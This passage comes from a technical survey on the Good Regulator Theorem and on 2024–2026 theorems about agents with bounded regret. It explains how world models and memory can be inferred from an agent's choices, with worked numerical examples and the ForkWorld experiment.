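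Harwood answered that reducing entropy is often necessary for reaching a goal, even if it isn't sufficient. A thermostat could average 25°C while the room varied evenly between −25°C and 75°C, but a better one would keep the room within a narrow range around 25°C. The commenter pointed out that a bad thermostat could keep the room just as steadily at 40°C. Harwood was more interested in the theory of agents than in building thermostats, and suggested "Good Entropy-Reducer Theorem" might have been a better name.

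The thermostat is a good counterexample to the title of the 1970 paper, if "model" has anything like its ordinary meaning. Wentworth remarked that the paper's theorem is trivial for feedback control.

A thermostat doesn't meet the conditions of Wentworth's version of the theorem, so it isn't a counterexample to it. The user's temperature setting resembles Y, the theorem's second input, because it determines which outputs are best. But the thermostat can take a new reading whenever it has to act, so it doesn't need to store an old one. It would need memory if it could measure the room only at noon and received the desired temperature in the evening.

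Virgo, Biehl and colleagues note in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (2025) that research on artificial life has produced many systems that manage without an obvious model. They propose a different way to justify Conant and Ashby's intuition. Their justification depends on how an observer interprets the agent.

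## From perfect optimality to bounded error, 2024 to 2026

Wentworth's theorem covers only regulators that never choose wrongly and store nothing they don't need, and no trained system meets both conditions. Since 2024, several researchers have proved theorems about agents with limited *regret*, which is how far an agent's performance falls short of the best possible. Most of these theorems also drop the requirement of minimal memory. The theorems come mainly from research on reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error, and only some of the papers cite Wentworth.

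### Reading a model off an agent's choices

In 2024, Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt showed that an agent with low regret across a wide enough range of changes in how its environment works must have learned an approximate causal model of that environment.

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, kept the environment fixed and varied the goals. The agent sees the environment's state, and each action leads to the next state with fixed probabilities. A goal can be a sequence of sub-goals, such as reaching one state and then another, and its depth is the number of sub-goals. An agent is competent up to depth n if, for every goal of that depth or less, its chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance.

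Suppose an observer wants to know the probability p that a certain action in state s leads to state s′. The observer gives the agent a goal with two ways to win. The agent has to try the action 100 times, and its opening move commits it either to reaching s′ at most k times or to reaching it more than k times. If p is 0.3, a competent agent picks "more than k" when k is well below 30 and "at most k" when k is well above 30. The point at which its choice switches therefore reveals p. In this way the observer can recover every transition probability, with an error of at most

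√(2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

For p = 0.3 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most 0.07 at a depth of 101 and 0.007 at a depth of 10,001. An agent can still be badly wrong about rare transitions. For p = 0.001, the bound at a depth of 101 is about 0.005, nearly five times p.

Richens and colleagues also prove that if an agent pursues only goals about the next state, even perfect choices give no useful bounds on the transition probabilities. Nayebi connects this to the weakness of the 1970 theorem, since a constant output can be enough for immediate control.

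Like the 1970 theorem, this result is about behaviour. The observer infers the model from the agent's answers but learns nothing about how the agent produces them.

Richens and colleagues assumed that the agent never randomizes and always sees the exact state. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, removed both assumptions. For agents that randomize, the proof requires δ to be below 1/2, because an agent that tosses a coin for its opening move and then does its best has at least half the best possible chance of success, yet its choices reveal nothing.

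The result for partial observation holds even if every state looks the same to the agent, which Cifuentes calls somewhat counterintuitive. The goals refer to the true states and have no deadline, so an agent can achieve them by moving at random, without knowing that it has succeeded. It needs to know p only to choose its first move. If the goals referred to observations instead, an agent that can't tell any states apart could be optimal without knowing anything about the environment.

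Cifuentes also found simpler tests for agents that don't randomize. The observer asks the agent to choose between r successes in a row and s failures in a row, and varies r and s. The error then shrinks roughly as log(n)/n, faster than 1/√n. Neither this proof nor the one by Richens and colleagues builds on Wentworth's theorem.

### Bets on future observations

Nayebi comes closest to extending Wentworth's regulator theorem to agents that make mistakes, though the paper cites Wentworth's selection-theorems programme and not the theorem itself. The agent sees only part of the environment's state, and its history consists of its past observations and actions. A test specifies some actions and an event that may follow them, such as a door coming into view after two left turns. The agent bets at even odds on whether the event will happen, and the environment then runs the actions.

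If the event has probability p, the margin m = |p − 1/2| measures how far the bet is from a coin toss. The better bet wins with probability 1/2 + m and the worse one with probability 1/2 − m. An agent that makes the worse bet with probability w therefore loses 2mw on average. As a share of the best possible result, its regret is

2mw / (1/2 + m) = w · 4m/(1 + 2m).

At a margin of 0.25, the better bet wins 75% of the time and the worse one 25%, so an agent that always takes the worse bet has a regret of 2/3. Low average regret therefore means that the agent rarely takes the worse bet on tests with large margins. If every margin is at least 0.25 and the average regret is 0.05, the agent takes the worse bet at most 7.5% of the time.

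The memory theorem follows from the same formula. Suppose two histories end in the same observation and leave the agent's memory in the same state, but some event has probability at least 1/2 + γ after the first and at most 1/2 − γ after the second. The two histories call for opposite bets, but the agent bets on the event with the same probability b after each because its observation and memory are the same. It is wrong with probability 1 − b after the first history and b after the second, so its average probability of being wrong is 1/2 for any b. Its average regret over the two histories is therefore at least c(γ)/2, where c(γ) = 4γ/(1 + 2γ).

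Now draw pairs of histories and tests at random, and let q be the share of draws in which the memory merges two histories that call for opposite bets with margins of at least γ. The average regret is then at least

q · c(γ)/2.

With γ = 0.25 and q = 0.3, this is 0.1. An agent whose average regret is 0.02 can merge such histories in at most 6% of draws.

Wentworth's theorem doesn't account for how much worse a regulator performs with a gap in its memory, so an optimal regulator needs even a memory state that is almost never useful. In Nayebi's theorem, a rare test adds little to q, so an agent can have low regret without the memory that test requires.

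### Even odds and many prices

In the earlier example with two readings of S, an agent needs only two memory states to bet optimally at even odds on S = 1. Storing two 1s and two 0s as the same state gives an average regret of at least 0.47, but storing conflicting readings with either pair adds no regret. The agent needs a third state to bet optimally at prices of both 0.3 and 0.7.

Nayebi proves that even-odds bets can't reveal the size of a probability, even if the agent plays perfectly. In his counterexample, the environment starts in one of two hidden states that look alike. After the first, which has probability p, the agent sees only 0s from then on, and after the second it sees only 1s. If p is above 1/2, the best policy is to bet on any event that includes the all-0s sequence and against any other, whether p is 0.6 or 0.9.

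To estimate p, Nayebi lets the agent choose between a bet on the event and a lottery with a known chance λ of winning. The agent should choose the bet whenever p is greater than λ. This is the same decision as whether to buy the bet at price λ. If the choice is repeated for K evenly spaced values of λ, the fraction of times the agent chooses the bet estimates p. For example, if p is 0.62 and λ takes the ten values 0.05, 0.15, ..., 0.95, a perfect agent chooses the bet six times, which gives an estimate of 0.6.

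The mean squared error of these estimates is at most twice the average regret plus 1/(4K²), where K is the number of lotteries. With ten lotteries, the root-mean-square error is at most 0.05 for a perfect agent and 0.15 for one with an average regret of 0.01. With one lottery, the bound for a perfect agent is 0.5, and the agent's choice shows only whether p is above or below one half.

For Wentworth's set of games to count as rich, each pair of posteriors needs only one game that separates them, however rare that game is and however little depends on it. Lotteries at closely spaced values of λ would meet this condition. Nayebi requires tests that come up often and have large margins, but the conclusion then holds even for agents that make mistakes. As Nayebi says, though, no theorem of this kind can show that an agent must draw distinctions that its goals never test.

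The memory theorem also works in only one direction. It requires a memory to separate certain histories, so an agent that remembers everything satisfies it. To show that two agents' memories are the same except for their labels, Nayebi assumes that neither memory draws unnecessary distinctions, an assumption similar to Wentworth's. That result also requires regret to approach zero and a test with opposite confident bets for every distinction the memories draw.

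Wentworth had hoped for theorems showing that agents contain separate modules. Nayebi derives what he calls "informational modularity" from tests that fall into separate blocks, but the proof shows only that memory must keep the distinctions needed for each block. An agent could store them all together rather than in separate modules.

### Remembering which environment one is in

Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026), in *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?*, studied agents that face one of several environments and have to work out which. If every good policy in two environments passes through the same state, but the right actions there are different, an agent has to act differently in that state to do nearly as well as the best policy in both. The state looks the same in both environments, so the difference has to come from the agent's memory. The paper cites Conant and Ashby but not Wentworth.

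The theorem gives a minimum distance between the agent's memory distributions in the two environments, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). Suppose every good policy reaches the shared state, a wrong action there costs 1, and delay barely reduces the value of a reward. If the agent falls at most 0.1 short of the best policy in each environment, the distance is at least 1 − 0.1 − 0.1 = 0.8.

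Under a second theorem, one can decode the environment's local dynamics from the agent's memory if the memory is good enough to predict the values of certain probe goals. This assumption is close to the conclusion, because a probe goal's value is itself an average over the possible next states.

To illustrate the theorems, Yamin and colleagues trained agents in ForkWorld, a small grid in which a corridor leads to a fork with an upper and a lower arm. The agent knows which arm it should reach, but in half of the cases the "up" and "down" actions are swapped, and most of the agents aren't told when this happens. They trained each type of agent for 5,000 episodes, with eight repetitions. Some agents used recurrent networks, which carry an internal state from one step to the next.

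After training the agents, the researchers tried to predict from each agent's internal state whether the actions were swapped. They also trained a decoder to predict the next state at the fork, and compared its error with the error from always guessing the most common next state.

| Agent | Success rate | Accuracy in detecting the swap on later visits to the fork | Decoder error (error from guessing) |
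|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 0.19 | 0.50 | 0.28 (0.28) |
| Window of three steps | 0.88 | 0.97 | 0.33 (0.47) |
| Recurrent, sees states | 0.75 | 0.97 | 0.17 (0.46) |
| Recurrent, sees states and actions | 0.78 | 1.00 | 0.28 (0.48) |
| No memory, knows about the swap | 1.00 | – | 0.00 (0.50) |
| Recurrent, knows about the swap | 0.78 | – | 0.00 (0.52) |

Once the agents with memory have tried an arm and returned to the fork, they store whether the actions are swapped. Their training doesn't explicitly limit what they store. The recurrent agents' failures are probably due to the difficulty of training them, since the recurrent agent given information about the swap does no better.

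The success rate of the agent without memory is weaker evidence for the theorem than it seems. An agent that guessed at the fork would succeed half the time, but this one does much worse. Yamin and colleagues attribute this to conflicting training signals, which leave the agent dithering at the fork. The theorem explains why an agent without memory can't be nearly optimal, but not why this one does worse than guessing.

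ForkWorld doesn't test the theorem's numerical bound either. The theorem compares an agent with the best policy for each environment, which takes the correct arm the first time it reaches the fork. Nothing in the corridor reveals the swap, so an agent that has to discover it first reaches the fork with the same memory in both environments. The theorem therefore implies that no such agent can be close enough to optimal for the bound to apply.

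### Counting bits

Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, calculate exactly how much an optimal policy for a single goal reveals about its environment. In their setting, a policy assigns one of m actions to each of n states, so there are mⁿ possible policies. The observer knows the goal but at first considers all possible transition probabilities equally likely.

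Swapping the effects of two actions in some state turns an environment where one policy is optimal into an equally likely environment where a different policy is optimal. Since ties have probability zero, each of the mⁿ policies is equally likely to be the single best one. Learning which policy is optimal therefore provides n log₂ m bits of information about the environment.

With 10 states and 4 actions, this is 20 bits. A full description of such an environment takes 360 independent probabilities, so the policy reveals very little of it. Writing down the policy also takes 20 bits, so a printed copy would contain just as much information. Harwood and colleagues make no claim about the form of an internal model. Their result covers only optimal policies without randomness or memory, and they leave open the case of nearly optimal policies.

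An older bound covers imperfect regulators and measures success by entropy, as Conant and Ashby did. Hugo Touchette and Seth Lloyd proved that a regulator can lower a system's entropy by at most the amount the best regulator could achieve without observations, plus the mutual information between the regulator and the system, which is the number of bits that one reveals about the other. Observing the system therefore helps only as far as the regulator's actions carry information about it.

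Suppose a system is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the regulator can flip it or leave it alone. Without observations, the regulator can't lower the entropy. With a reading that is correct 80% of the time, it can flip the system whenever the reading is 1, which leaves the system at 0 in 80% of cases. The entropy falls from 1 bit to 0.72, and the reduction of 0.28 bits equals the information the reading gives about the system. Harwood and colleagues point out that the bound covers only entropy reduction over a single step.

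*The Algorithmic Regulator* (Ruffini, 2025) replaces entropy with the length of the shortest program that produces the system's output. A regulator is good if the output has a shorter description with the regulator on than with it off, so it doesn't have to be optimal. Ruffini argues that the bigger this difference, the more likely the regulator and the world share structure, meaning that knowing the regulator's program shortens the description of the world. He calls this shared structure a model, and by this standard even a simple on/off thermostat has one.

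### Beliefs that an observer supplies

Virgo and colleagues cite posts by Wentworth and Baez to show that the 1970 proof doesn't prove the claim in its paper's title. Their own theorem covers every successful regulator, but it uses a different definition of having a model. An observer chooses a "good set" of combined states of the agent and its environment. The agent is a good regulator if, from some starting points, the combined state never leaves that set. All state changes are deterministic, and the framework has no measure of regret.

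Suppose a thermostat keeps a room between 19°C and 25°C, and in normal operation the heating is on only below 23°C and off only above 21°C. An observer can interpret "on" as the belief that the room is between 19°C and 23°C, and "off" as the belief that it is between 21°C and 25°C. In general, the observer takes a set of combined agent and environment states that the system never leaves once inside, and interprets each agent state as the belief that the environment is in one of the states paired with it in that set.

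These beliefs change rationally. After an action and a sensor reading, a reasoner who knew how the environment works could rule out some of its possible next states. The new belief must include every state that remains possible, though it can include others, which amounts to forgetting something. The beliefs always meet this requirement because the combined state stays inside the chosen set, so the environment's next state is always among those paired with the agent's next state.

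The model may be trivial. Virgo and colleagues give the example of a doorstop, which has only one internal state. An observer can interpret it as always believing that the door is within the range where it should be, but this belief never changes and explains nothing about the doorstop. Virgo and colleagues therefore reject Conant and Ashby's conclusion that designers should always begin by building a model.

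Nayebi's tests would distinguish the detective from the doorstop, because an agent with a single memory state has high regret if different histories often call for opposite confident bets about what will happen next. The theorem by Virgo and colleagues includes no such tests, and it doesn't identify the agent's real environment. If an agent could regulate several different environments, an observer could interpret it as having a model of any one of them.
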